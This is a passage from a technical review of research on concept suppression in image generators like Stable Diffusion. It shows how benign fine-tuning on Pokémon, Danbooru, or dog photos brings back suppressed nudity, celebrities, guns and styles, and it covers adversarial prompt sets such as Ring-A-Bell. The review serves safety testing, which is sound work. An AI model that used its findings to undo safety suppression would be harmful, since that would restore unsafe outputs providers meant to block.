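| No suppression (base model) | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
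| ESD, full training both times | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA both times | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full training both times | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA both times | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The base model's nudity rate fell slightly after each kind of training, so the drawings do not make Stable Diffusion produce more nudity in general. Only the suppressed models got worse. One measure of their loss is how much fine-tuning closed the gap between a suppressed model and the base model trained on the same drawings. Pokémon training closed between 18% and 41% of the gap, depending on the row, and Danbooru training closed between 43% and 71%.

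Kim and colleagues warn that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, so it could also misread Pokémon, many of which are round. Such errors should also have raised the base model's detection rate after Pokémon training, but its rate on ordinary prompts about people fell from 14% to 12%. The drawing style alone therefore doesn't seem to set off the detector.

The averages combine prompt sets with very different results. On Six-CD, whose prompts explicitly ask for nudity, the fully trained ESD model went from 24% to 34% after fine-tuning on Pokémon and to 71% after fine-tuning on Danbooru. The base model scored 77% after training on Danbooru, so fine-tuning ESD on Danbooru had removed almost all of the suppression on these prompts. On the country-and-"body" prompts, the same ESD model rose from 1% to only 3% after Pokémon and 15% after Danbooru.

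The suppression weakened very little when Kim and colleagues applied ESD by full training and then fine-tuned the model on Pokémon images through a LoRA. The share of nude images rose from 1.8% to 2.3%, while a broader measure of unsafe images fell from 9.2% to 8.9%. This setup is close to the games studio's, and the result is a reason not to assume that every customer's LoRA undoes the suppression.

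Much less training can be enough. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) present ResAlign, a suppression method meant to withstand later training. To show the need for it, they trained five existing suppressed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps each, with one image per step. The images came from DreamBench++, a benchmark for personalised models, or DiffusionDB, a collection of pictures users made with Stable Diffusion. The rates below are percentages for I2P's sexual prompts, averaged over three runs.

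| Suppressed model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 |

The base model scores 36.0% on the same prompts, so SafeGen ended up with almost no suppression. AdvUnlearn had the best score of the five before fine-tuning and the second worst after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, so a low rate on release is a poor guide to the rate after a customer trains the model. The two LCFDSD models are particularly disappointing because they were designed to resist deliberate retraining on unsafe pictures.

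Li, Gu and colleagues do not report the base model's rate after training on these two collections. After four other kinds of harmless training, on images of a dog, paintings, Pokémon and faces, its rate stayed between 32.4% and 36.5%. The rises in the table therefore probably have something to do with suppression, though they may not.

### Celebrities, characters and objects

Suriyakumar and colleagues applied seven suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in four tasks, fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps, and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds.

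| Task | Suppressed | Fine-tuning pictures | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 100 people | 250 portraits of ten other celebrities | Images that a face classifier recognises as the suppressed person |
| Character | Iron Man | Nine other characters, such as Gandalf and Luigi | Images in which a vision-language model finds Iron Man |
| Objects | Cars, ships and birds | 40 pictures of fish, roses, oak trees and the like | Images that CLIP matches to the suppressed object |
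| Unsafe content | Hate, self-harm, violence and harassment | Pictures from I2P prompts with an inappropriateness score of 0% | Images that the classifier Q16 calls inappropriate |

The results, in percent before and after fine-tuning, were these:

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | not measurable |
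| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| ScissorHands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff's object score changed most strikingly. Before fine-tuning, the model drew almost no cars, ships or birds on request, but after fine-tuning on 40 pictures of other things, it drew them almost every time. UCE barely changed in any task, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it with full fine-tuning, a harder test than the LoRA they used on the other methods. They switched to full fine-tuning for UCE after a LoRA brought back none of the suppressed content.

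The results for MACE are less clear. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest return in all four tasks, but their figures show a slight fall for objects. The Iron Man column is the weakest evidence, because it comes from five prompts with five seeds each, and MACE's score after fine-tuning is 26.7% ± 16.7 points.

The pattern held for three methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1. After fine-tuning, recognition of suppressed celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% with ESD, and from 0.2% to 0.4% with UCE. However, Iron Man did not return at all when the ESD version of this model was fine-tuned.

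Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested whether suppressing more concepts at once makes the suppression more fragile. They varied the number of objects from one to five and the number of celebrities up to 100. With ESD, the return of suppressed concepts grew sharply as their number increased. The other six methods showed no such trend. They could not run this test on fictional characters, because suppressing more than one badly damaged the model's images of the others.

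George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tracked the return of suppressed concepts in stages. For each concept, a language model listed ten related subjects in five levels of decreasing similarity. For "golf ball", the list starts with golf clubs and golf tees, moves through tennis balls and frisbees, and ends with piano keyboards. They trained the suppressed model on 50 pictures of one subject, then 50 of the next, up to 500 in total.

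The harmless pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3, not the base model. This matters because a suppressed model trained on its own base model's pictures might recover the concept simply by imitating them. The generator was instructed to avoid the suppressed concept, golf balls, and a classifier was used to discard any pictures that still contained them.

George and colleagues counted a concept as returned when a classifier found it in at least 30% of the test images and the CLIP score was within 0.02 of the base model's.

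In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated the ten-stage test on the same backbone. Both groups tested Receler, a method that inserts small adapters and trains them against adversarial prompts. The table shows how often the classifier found the concept and the stage at which the concept returned.

| Method and concept | George: before → after ten stages | George: returned at stage | Aladawi: before | Aladawi: returned at stage |
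|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, golf ball | 0% → 54% | 4 | about 5% | 1 |
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | 8% → 44% | 5 | about 5% | 6 |
| UCE, golf ball | 1% → 11% | never | 80% | suppression failed |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 31% → 53% | suppression failed | 11% | never |
| Receler, golf ball | 0% → 4% | never | about 5% | never |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0% → 13% | never | 0% | never |

Both groups found that ESD-u's suppression is fragile under harmless fine-tuning and that Receler's withstands it. Their UCE models differed even before fine-tuning: one group's removed golf balls but kept much of Van Gogh's style, while the other's removed the style but kept the golf balls. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that differences in the settings and the format of the text encodings explain this. Because UCE models can differ this much, a finding that UCE survives fine-tuning applies only to the models tested, and a tester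 has to check the one at hand.

Dogs came back more completely than golf balls. With ESD, George and colleagues' classifier found dogs in 18% of images before fine-tuning and in 100% after all ten stages. With UCE, the rate rose from 0% to 5%. For Pikachu, it rose from 0% to 39% with ESD and from 0% to 2% with UCE.

### Violence and artists' styles

The evidence on violent and otherwise disturbing pictures is weaker, mainly because the initial suppression was poor. Kim and colleagues used ESD against harmful content in general and measured the results with Q16. The base model scored 82.0%, and ESD lowered this only to 46.9% with full training and 41.4% with a LoRA. After training on Pokémon images, the two suppressed models scored 61.0% and 60.3%, while the same training lowered the base model's score to 74.7%. The training therefore closed about half of the gap between the suppressed models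 and the base model, but a provider would probably not have relied on either suppressed model, since both already failed more than 40% of the time.

For Van Gogh's style, Kim and colleagues prompted the models with the titles of ten of his famous works and used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched the prompts. The base model scored 0.313, and fully trained ESD reduced this to 0.173. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 0.213 with Pokémon images and 0.253 with Danbooru images.

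These scores probably understate how much of the suppressed style returned. The fine-tuned model simplifies everything into cartoon shapes, which lowers the match with a prompt for *Starry Night* even when the swirling brushwork is back. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no standard measure of style exists. George and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training a classifier to recognise Van Gogh's style. It detected the style in 70% of images from a SalUn model after fine-tuning, up from 15% before.

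### Suppressed concepts that nobody asked for

The results so far come mostly from prompts that ask for the suppressed concept or hint at it. The studio's artists never type such prompts, so it also matters whether the concept appears when the prompt doesn't call for it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suppressed cars with MACE, fine-tuned the model, asked for "a photo of an airplane" and got a car. To find out how common this is, they ran about 2,000 prompts for objects that the model should still draw. Suppressed objects appeared most often with SDD after they suppressed five objects, in 0.77% of the images, or about 15. EraseDiff, ScissorHands and SalUn produced no such images, although cars, ships and birds came back almost completely in those models when the prompt named them.

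The count includes only images in which the suppressed object was absent before fine-tuning and present after it. Any two versions of a model will differ in a few images by chance, so a one-sided count will rarely be zero. To tell a real effect from chance, one would also need to count the images in which the object disappeared.

The results on Kim and colleagues' ordinary prompts about people are more worrying. With SDD applied as a LoRA, the share of images with exposed body parts rose from 1% to 5% after Pokémon training and to 19% after Danbooru training, above the base model's 14%. With ESD applied as a LoRA, the share rose less, from 2% to 3% after Pokémon training and to 8% after Danbooru training.

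### Newer models

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a much newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4. They asked it for "a portrait of a person, signed by the artist". Before fine-tuning, 3% of the portraits had a signature. After 2,000 steps on Pokémon pictures, none of which has a signature, the figure was 25%. With Danbooru pictures it was around 30%, but a few of those do have signatures.

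Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that training had suppressed signatures and that fine-tuning released them. The cause could also be simpler, since the fine-tuned model makes drawings, and drawings are signed more often than photographs. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody outside the company has a version of FLUX.1 from before its safety work. Kim and colleagues also report that nudity increased after 1,500 steps, but they give only example images and no percentages.

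These experiments need a control because harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nothing has been suppressed. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer, direction-predicting transformer from scratch on nearly eight million synthetic pictures, after removing every picture that a safety classifier had flagged, and applied no suppression method. On a test made up mostly of adversarial prompts, 16.6% of the model's images were unsafe, rising to 25.3% after fine-tuning on a small set of entirely safe real photographs.

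Nothing had been suppressed in this model, so the rise could not have come from suppressed content returning. The change from synthetic to real images may explain much of it, since the same model trained from the start on filtered real images scored 23.1%. Someone who saw only the scores from before and after fine-tuning could easily have mistaken the rise for a failure of suppression.

For Stable Diffusion XL, Li, Gu and colleagues report results only for models protected with ResAlign, whose rates rose from 3.3% to 4.4% or 5.9% after LoRA training. None of the experiments described here tests an established suppression method on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 both before and after fine-tuning. The evidence that harmless training undoes suppression is therefore strong for Stable Diffusion 1.4, decent for 2.1, and thin for the models a studio would be more likely to choose today.

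### Where suppression had already failed

In Suriyakumar and colleagues' test, SalUn's unsafe-content score rose by just 3.2 points after fine-tuning, from 84.0% to 87.2%, and UCE's rose by 2.1 points from 64.9%. These small increases aren't evidence of durability, because a model that already produces the unwanted concept most of the time can't get much worse. A table that shows only the change in score will make such a model look stable.

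The same problem affects SalUn on objects, where the starting score was 83.1% and varied widely between seeds, and SDD on celebrities, where the starting score was 55.6%. On unsafe content, SDD left the model unable to produce usable images of anything, so that entry in the table is empty. In George and colleagues' tests, before any fine-tuning, SPM still produced Van Gogh's style in 73% of images and UCE still produced Picasso's in 51%.

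A model can also be wrongly labeled robust. George and colleagues label MACE and Receler robust on nudity because their CLIP scores stayed below the second threshold, but the rate at which their classifier found nudity rose from 16% to 70% for MACE and from 0% to 61% for Receler. A low CLIP score means that an image matches the whole prompt poorly, and such an image can still show a naked person. The classifier's rate is therefore the better measure for a safety test.

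### Were the training pictures really harmless?

The papers use words such as "unrelated" and "benign" for very different kinds of data. Suriyakumar and colleagues call their images both "seemingly unrelated" and in-domain, meaning of the same general kind as the suppressed concept. In the celebrity task, they taught the model ten famous faces and found that it recovered many of a hundred others that had been suppressed. The training captions and test prompts even used the same wording, "A portrait of" followed by the name. This is a realistic risk for a company whose customers upload portraits, but the result is little evidence of the risk for a studio that uploads cartoons.

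Their unsafe-content task has a similar weakness. The training prompts came from I2P, the same collection as the test prompts, and differ only in that Q16 had flagged none of the ten images generated from each. The object task separates training from test material better, because fish, roses and oak trees have little in common with cars and ships, although the caption "a photo of the" appears in both sets here too. The published list of training objects also includes two actors, apparently by mistake.

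George and colleagues write in their abstract that concepts return even after training on "general or unrelated prompts". Their ten-stage design can't show this for golf balls, because the model may already have been trained on golf clubs, tees and driving ranges before it is trained on a piano keyboard. Their supplement describes the order of the stages inconsistently, once as increasing distance from the suppressed concept and once as increasing similarity. Aladawi and colleagues started with the subjects closest to the suppressed concept and moved to more distant ones. Their fastest return, golf balls after only 50 pictures, therefore followed training on the subject closest to golf balls, even though they write in their abstract of "entirely unrelated" data.

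Danbooru was deliberately chosen as a doubtful case of harmless images. The base model has no suppression to undo, yet training it on Danbooru raised its rate of exposed body parts on ordinary prompts about people from 14% to 23%. These pictures evidently push any model somewhat towards nudity, so part of the large Danbooru effect in the suppressed models is ordinary learning rather than a loss of suppression. The Naruto set didn't have this effect on ordinary prompts, but it raised the base model's rate on the "body" prompts from 50% to 62%. DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB both contain pictures of people, so they are closer to nudity than the Pokémon images are.

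The Pokémon results have none of these problems. The set contains no people, the captions contain no harmful words, and the base model's rate did not rise. In an even smaller test, Kim and colleagues used DreamBooth to train a LoRA on five photographs of sneakers, starting from a model with nudity suppressed. They then moved the LoRA to the base model and asked for a naked woman with the sneakers. Of the resulting images, 62% were harmful, compared with 32% for a LoRA trained on the same sneakers without the suppression. The first LoRA had learned something that promotes nudity and can't have come from the sneaker photographs.

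*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example outside nudity. The researchers suppressed guns in Stable Diffusion, then taught the model to draw one particular dog from four photographs. When they had suppressed guns with ESD, fine-tuning with DreamBooth raised the share of gun prompts that produced a gun from 2% to 24%. The share reached 6% with a LoRA and 10% with Custom Diffusion, which trains only a small part of the model. When they had used their own suppression method without its protective step, DreamBooth raised the share from 0% to 34%.

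The UCE model's failure rate again changed little in this test, rising from 8% to 10% with DreamBooth or a LoRA and to 14% with Custom Diffusion. These rates are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 test images, so a two-point rise may be a single image. On adversarial prompts, the model's failure rate was already 36% before fine-tuning and rose to 48% after DreamBooth fine-tuning on the dog.

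## Why suppressed concepts come back

The four dog photographs that Li and colleagues used contain no guns, and the Pokémon pictures contain no people. If a model draws guns or naked bodies after training on these images, it cannot have learned to do so from them, so the ability must already have been in its weights.

The usual explanation is that suppression stops prompts from triggering a concept but leaves the model able to draw it, and later training restores the link between the two. There is good evidence that the ability survives. It is much less clear why harmless training would restore the link, and any answer has to explain why such training easily undoes ESD's suppression but leaves UCE's mostly intact.

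### Does the ability survive?

Researchers have repeatedly made suppressed models produce the suppressed concept by changing only the prompt, so at least part of the ability often survives.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests whether suppressed models can still complete a picture of the suppressed concept. The base model runs the first five of 50 denoising steps, and the suppressed model runs the rest. Across ten objects and three art styles, a classifier found the concept in 42.7% of the finished pictures with UCE, 37.8% with ESD-x and 32.5% with ESD-u, compared with 4.4%, 3.6% and 1.0% when the suppressed models ran all 50 steps. The picture is still mostly noise after five steps, so the suppressed models can evidently still generate most of the detail in a church or a golf ball.

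Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on pictures of the concept, scored only 1.1% in the handover test. Some of that low score may reflect general damage rather than removal of the concept, because the model also drew unrelated objects badly. The classifier recognised them in 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for UCE.

A concept can return only if the model keeps some ability to produce it, but that ability doesn't predict that the concept will return. UCE, for example, had the highest handover score of the seven methods at five steps, yet it is among the methods that best withstand harmless fine-tuning.

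Two other experiments train suppressed models on the suppressed concept itself. This is not harmless fine-tuning, but it can show how easily the concept can be recovered. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used DreamBooth for 500 steps on ten kinds of object. Recognition rose from 0.5% to 47.0% in ESD models and from 11.2% to 58.3% in UCE models. However, a model never trained on images of parachutes could also learn to draw them from photographs. Liu and Zhang did not test such a model, so their results can't separate recovery from ordinary learning.

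Running ESD's training in reverse also brought ESD models to 76.7%, slightly above the base model's 74.9%. The paper's formula for the training target uses the symbol for the original weights, but the text says the signal comes from the suppressed model. If the base model supplied the target, the training merely taught the ESD models to copy the base model.

The other experiment, in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), comes closer to a comparison. It added a new LoRA to each of six frozen suppressed models and trained it for 100 steps, one picture at a time, on Van Gogh-style images from the base model. The suppression score, which is high when the style rarely appears, ended between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune, but AdvUnlearn's fell only from 92% to 72.5%. The same training therefore doesn't teach the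 style to every model, which suggests that the other four were recovering some knowledge of it that they had kept. The comparison is imperfect because AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, so the new LoRA had to work with altered encodings.

### What the fine-tuning weights learn

If fine-tuning reopens a blocked route to a concept, part of the weight change should reverse the change that suppressed the concept. Kim and colleagues looked for this reversal in two ways.

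Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned ESD models on Pokémon pictures and tested them throughout with one suggestive prompt. The share of images that NudeNet flagged rose steeply in the early steps, both with full fine-tuning and with a LoRA. Kernel inception distance, which measures the difference between generated and training pictures, fell more gradually. In samples taken every 200 steps, nudity appears before the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first move back towards the base model before taking on the new style.

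The timing fits that account, but it also fits a simpler one. Suppression may depend on a delicate balance among many weights, and any small change could upset it before the model has learned much about cartoons. Ruling this out would require changing the weights at random by the same amount and counting the nude images. The two curves also use different units, so which one moves first depends partly on what counts as a large change. Both curves come from a single prompt, chosen because it produces photographs early in training and drawings later.

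In a second experiment, the researchers applied ESD as a LoRA, the safety LoRA, and then trained another LoRA on Pokémon pictures. When they subtracted the safety LoRA from the base model, a merely suggestive prompt produced nudity. Subtracting the Pokémon LoRA from the base model instead made an explicit prompt produce less nudity than before, so the Pokémon LoRA seems to have learned the inverse of the safety LoRA.

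A single weight shows the logic. Suppose it is 1.0 in the base model, the safety LoRA adds −0.4, and the Pokémon LoRA adds 0.3:

| Combination | Weight |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 |
| Suppressed model | 0.6 |
| Suppressed model after fine-tuning | 0.9 |
| Base model minus the Pokémon LoRA | 0.7 |
| Base model plus the Pokémon LoRA | 1.3 |

Subtracting the Pokémon LoRA takes the base model most of the way to the suppressed one, and adding it overshoots the base model.

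The published evidence for the subtraction consists of a few images from one prompt and a more explicit version of it, with no percentages. It also lacks a control. Subtracting any LoRA trained on cartoons might reduce nudity, perhaps by damaging pictures of people in general. Kim and colleagues could have checked this by subtracting a Pokémon LoRA trained on the base model, which had no suppression to reverse.

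Their sneaker experiment has that control, and it is the best evidence for the inverse. The LoRA trained on the suppressed model made the base model produce nearly twice as many harmful images as the LoRA trained without suppression. The overshoot in the table is consistent with this result. The experiment used only one prompt and one pair of LoRAs, so it needs repeating with other subjects and random seeds.

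### Which weights carry the suppression

Fine-tuning the weights that a suppression method edited does not always bring the concept back. Suriyakumar and colleagues suppressed 100 celebrities with UCE, which edits only the cross-attention layers, and then fine-tuned either those layers alone or the whole image network. A face classifier recognised the celebrities in 0.1% of images before fine-tuning, 0.1% after training only the cross-attention layers, and 0.3% after training the whole network.

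They also varied which weights ESD changes when erasing two concepts, one celebrity and Iron Man. Changes to the cross-attention layers mattered most for keeping the concepts from returning, and letting ESD change all the weights helped only slightly more. Both concepts are names, which are well suited to a method that changes how the network responds to words, so the finding may not hold for nudity or violence.

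Aladawi and colleagues found a similar difference in their ten-stage test. With ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, Van Gogh's style never returned, and golf balls returned at stage 4, compared with stage 1 for ESD-u. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to standard fine-tuning updating the same weights as ESD-u. But full fine-tuning also updates the cross-attention layers, and Suriyakumar and colleagues showed that training those layers does not necessarily undo an edit made there.

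They also suggest that golf balls return sooner than Van Gogh's style because the network stores objects more compactly than styles. The gap is uncertain, because in George and colleagues' version of the test, the two concepts returned just one stage apart with ESD-u.

The location of the edit can't be the whole explanation. UCE, MACE and SDD all change cross-attention, yet the celebrities suppressed with UCE did not return, those suppressed with MACE partly returned, and those suppressed with SDD returned almost completely. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE holds because it maps the unwanted name directly to a general term such as "person", whereas MACE's equation redirects the surrounding words. They did not test this by changing only the mapping in one method.

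Li and colleagues studied attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. They fine-tuned the base model on unrelated concepts and identified the 30 heads whose output changed least in direction and strength. After they suppressed a concept and then fine-tuned the model, these stable heads produced output closer to the base model's than other heads did. They conclude that stable heads readily return to their original behaviour, so a suppression method should avoid relying on them.

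That comparison alone can't show that the stable heads moved back towards the base model. Suppression may have moved them less in the first place, in which case they would be closer to the base model without having come back. Measuring the same distances before fine-tuning would settle this. Selecting heads that changed little under fine-tuning also favours the result.

### Repairing the damage that suppression did

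A more specific explanation is that suppressing nudity also slightly worsens the model's pictures of other things. Fine-tuning on those things corrects the errors, and the most direct way to correct them may be to undo the suppression.

The small UCE example from earlier, where a word's old output equals its encoding, can show this. The edit moves "nude" from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), as intended, but it also moves "person" from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.25). "Tree" stays at (1, 0). Suppose a customer fine-tunes this matrix on pictures of clothed people and trees, and that the best outputs for those words are still the old ones. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two weights that produce the second number. The pictures then require

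$$a=0\ \text{ for "tree"},\qquad a+0.5\,b=0.5\ \text{ for "person"},$$

so $b=1$. These are the base model's weights, and "nude" gives (1, 1) again. The suppression is gone, although no training picture showed a naked body.

Gradient training on pictures of people alone moves $(a,b)$ from $(0,\,0.5)$ to $(0.2,\,0.6)$ and stops there, because the output for "person" is now correct. The second number for "nude" rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so a little over half of the suppression is lost. Training on pictures of trees alone changes nothing, because there is no error to correct. The example also explains why a concept tends to return more strongly when the training pictures are closer to it.

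Real encodings have 768 numbers, so an edit has much more room to change "nude" without disturbing "person". UCE's preservation terms make use of that room, which may be why its edits last. ESD's loss has no term that protects other prompts.

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that suppression leaves the weights close to the base model's but away from any optimum of the ordinary training loss, so further ordinary training brings them back. They tested this on a small image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. After suppressing one class, they trained the model for up to 60,000 steps on new pictures of the other nine and recorded the highest rate at which the suppressed class reappeared.

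After 1,000 steps of Sfront, a gradient-ascent method, the rate was 91% to 100%, depending on the class. After 10,000 steps of SalUn it was 28% to 72%, and doubling the length of the suppression generally reduced it. Yuan and colleagues' own method trains the model to draw an ordinary alternative when prompted for the unwanted class, and the rate was 1% to 20% after 20,000 steps. The method's loss has the same form as the ordinary training loss, so the model can settle at a new optimum.

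They remark that Sfront was the easiest to reverse "despite" doing the most damage to other pictures, but this is what one would expect if fine-tuning works by repairing damage. Their larger test, on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, also fits this explanation. After 1,000 steps of suppressing Van Gogh's style, ESD and EraseDiff had the worst scores for general image quality, and the style came back in every test image. SalUn had better image quality, and the style came back in 78% of test images.

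This supports the repair explanation but doesn't establish it, because the methods differ in many other ways. The fine-tuning pictures in the Van Gogh test also came from the base model and showed the same objects in dozens of other styles, so the fine-tuning closely resembled the base model's original training. The details of Yuan and colleagues' account also fit ESD poorly. They attribute the problem partly to a loss on pictures the model should still be able to make, which ESD doesn't have, and partly to targets that change during training, whereas ESD takes its targets from a frozen model.

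Aladawi and colleagues describe the same idea with gradients. A training step on cartoons also improves the model's nude pictures if the gradients of the two losses have a positive dot product, meaning that they point in broadly the same direction. Their formula has the wrong sign because it uses the gradient of the unlearning loss instead of the gradient of the loss on nude pictures. With the unlearning loss, a positive product would mean that the step also lowers that loss, which strengthens the suppression.

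### A proposition that doesn't explain the return

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that some return is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning data overlap with the suppressed concept. They replace the network with a single matrix $W$, which estimates the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. With $\alpha$ for the share of the picture that remains at the chosen noise level, called $\bar\alpha_t$ earlier, the noisy picture and the loss are

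$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon,\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

The suppressed concept is a set of directions $C$, and multiplying by the matrix $P_C$ keeps only the part of a picture that lies in $C$. They treat suppression as successful when $P_CW=0$. The proposition then states that

$$\lVert P_C\nabla L\rVert_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S).$$

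The left side is the size of the gradient inside $C$. $S$ is the set of directions the fine-tuning gradients span. $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue of the product, is meant to measure how much $S$ overlaps with $C$.

The gradient can be worked out exactly. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the average of $x_tx_t^\top$ over the fine-tuning data. Since the noise is independent of the picture,

$$\nabla L=2\big(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,I\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_C\nabla L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,P_C .$$

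The data term vanishes because $P_CW=0$. The gradient inside $C$ is the same for cartoons, nude pictures or any other data, so overlap does not affect it.

For example, suppose a picture consists of two numbers, one for ordinary content and one for nudity, and let $\alpha=0.64$, so that $x_t=0.8\,x_0+0.6\,\epsilon$. If both numbers have variance 1 in the original training data, both diagonal entries of the best $W$ are 0.6. Suppressing nudity sets the second entry to zero. The gradient for that entry is then −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, whether or not the fine-tuning pictures contain nudity.

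The overlap term $\gamma$ is also a problem because it is a smallest eigenvalue, which is zero if even one direction in $S$ is at right angles to $C$. In this model, the random noise pushes the gradients in every direction, so $S$ is the whole space and $\gamma$ is zero unless $C$ is the whole space too. In the example, the gradient's size is 1.2, but the proposition's lower bound is 0, which is correct but gives no information about overlap.

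A second inequality bounds the size of the resulting weight change, but it contains the same $\gamma$, so it is also uninformative. The stated bound is twice what the proof in the appendix supports.

The more basic difficulty is what a returning weight means. Let $s$ be the variance of the nudity number in the fine-tuning data. Training moves the second weight towards

$$w=\frac{0.6}{0.64\,s+0.36}.$$

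Cartoons without nudity have $s=0$, which gives $w=1.67$. Now take a noisy picture whose second number is 0.8. The model estimates the noise as $0.8\,w$, and the cleaned-up value is $(0.8-0.6\times\text{noise})/0.8$:

| Model | Weight | Estimated noise | Nudity left in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 .6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| "Suppressed" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fully trained on cartoons | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

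After training on cartoons, the weight is well above zero, but the model treats everything in the nudity direction as noise and removes it. Weights returning to $C$ therefore don't show that the concept has returned. The model with the zero weight estimates no noise in that direction, so it keeps everything there instead of suppressing it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues still show experimentally that suppressed concepts return, and they acknowledge that their analysis covers only a linear model. But their proposition doesn't identify the cause, and because its gradient is the same for all data, it can't explain why some fine-tuning sets do more harm than others.

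### Tests that would separate the explanations

A suppressed concept may return because fine-tuning repairs the side effects of suppression, because any change to the weights disrupts a fragile block, or because the training images teach the concept directly. These explanations lead to different predictions. Direct teaching is implausible for Pokémon images but possible for a borderline dataset such as Danbooru.

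| Test | Repair | Fragile block | Direct teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the suppressed model's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning does | Little return | Return | No return |
| Fine-tune on harmless pictures from the suppressed model itself | Little return | Return | Little return |
| Fine-tune a model that never learned the concept | Concept stays absent | Concept stays absent | Concept appears |
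| Fine-tune, then delete the part of the weight change that opposes the suppression | Return mostly disappears | Return mostly remains | Return mostly remains |

In the second test, the fine-tuning must change the weights as much as training on outside pictures would. Otherwise, a low rate might only mean that the weights had barely changed.

The last test compares the weight change from suppression with the weight change from fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity is −1 if they point in exactly opposite directions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For unrelated changes to a 320 by 768 matrix, its magnitude would typically be about 0.002, so even −0.05 would be a clear sign of reversal. In the small example, the similarity is −0.45 after training on people alone and −1 after training on people and trees.

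Before any fine-tuning, a tester can compute the ordinary training loss on the customer's pictures for both the base model and the suppressed model. If the repair explanation is right, suppressed models with a larger gap between the two losses should lose more of their suppression when trained on those pictures.

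## Measuring safety and image quality before and after

Drift is the difference between a model's harmful-output rates before and after fine-tuning. Both rates are estimates, and their errors can easily be larger than the drift. To measure drift in the games studio's model, a tester has to choose prompts, generate images, run a detector on them, calculate the uncertainty, and check that the model still generates usable images.

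### Choosing the prompts

Researchers have built several public sets of test prompts for different purposes.

| Prompt set | Origin of the prompts | What a rise after fine-tuning means |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | Real users of image generators | People may get the concept without plainly asking for it |
| ViSU | Ordinary captions rewritten by a language model to be unsafe | Plain descriptions of harmful scenes work again |
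| Six-CD | Explicit requests written for a benchmark | Direct requests work again |
| Ring-A-Bell | An automated search for inputs that defeat suppression | The model has become easier to attack |

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the I2P prompts to show that Stable Diffusion can produce inappropriate pictures even when the prompt seems harmless. ViSU comes from Safe-CLIP, a project to make the CLIP network ignore unsafe content. Ring-A-Bell finds prompts with a genetic search, which repeatedly varies them and keeps the most promising ones. Nobody at the studio would type the resulting prompts, so Ring-A-Bell matters mainly if the studio gives other people access to the model.

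I2P is the most widely used of the four, but it has known faults. *PromptGuard* (2025), a paper on another safety method, describes some of I2P's category labels as wrong and leaves out its sexual prompts because of their low quality. Suriyakumar and colleagues created a further problem in their unsafe-content test by using the detector Q16 both to select I2P prompts and to score the models. They kept the prompts for which Q16 had flagged at least seven of ten pictures. This selection keeps prompts that reliably cause false alarms and drops prompts whose harmful pictures Q16 misses.

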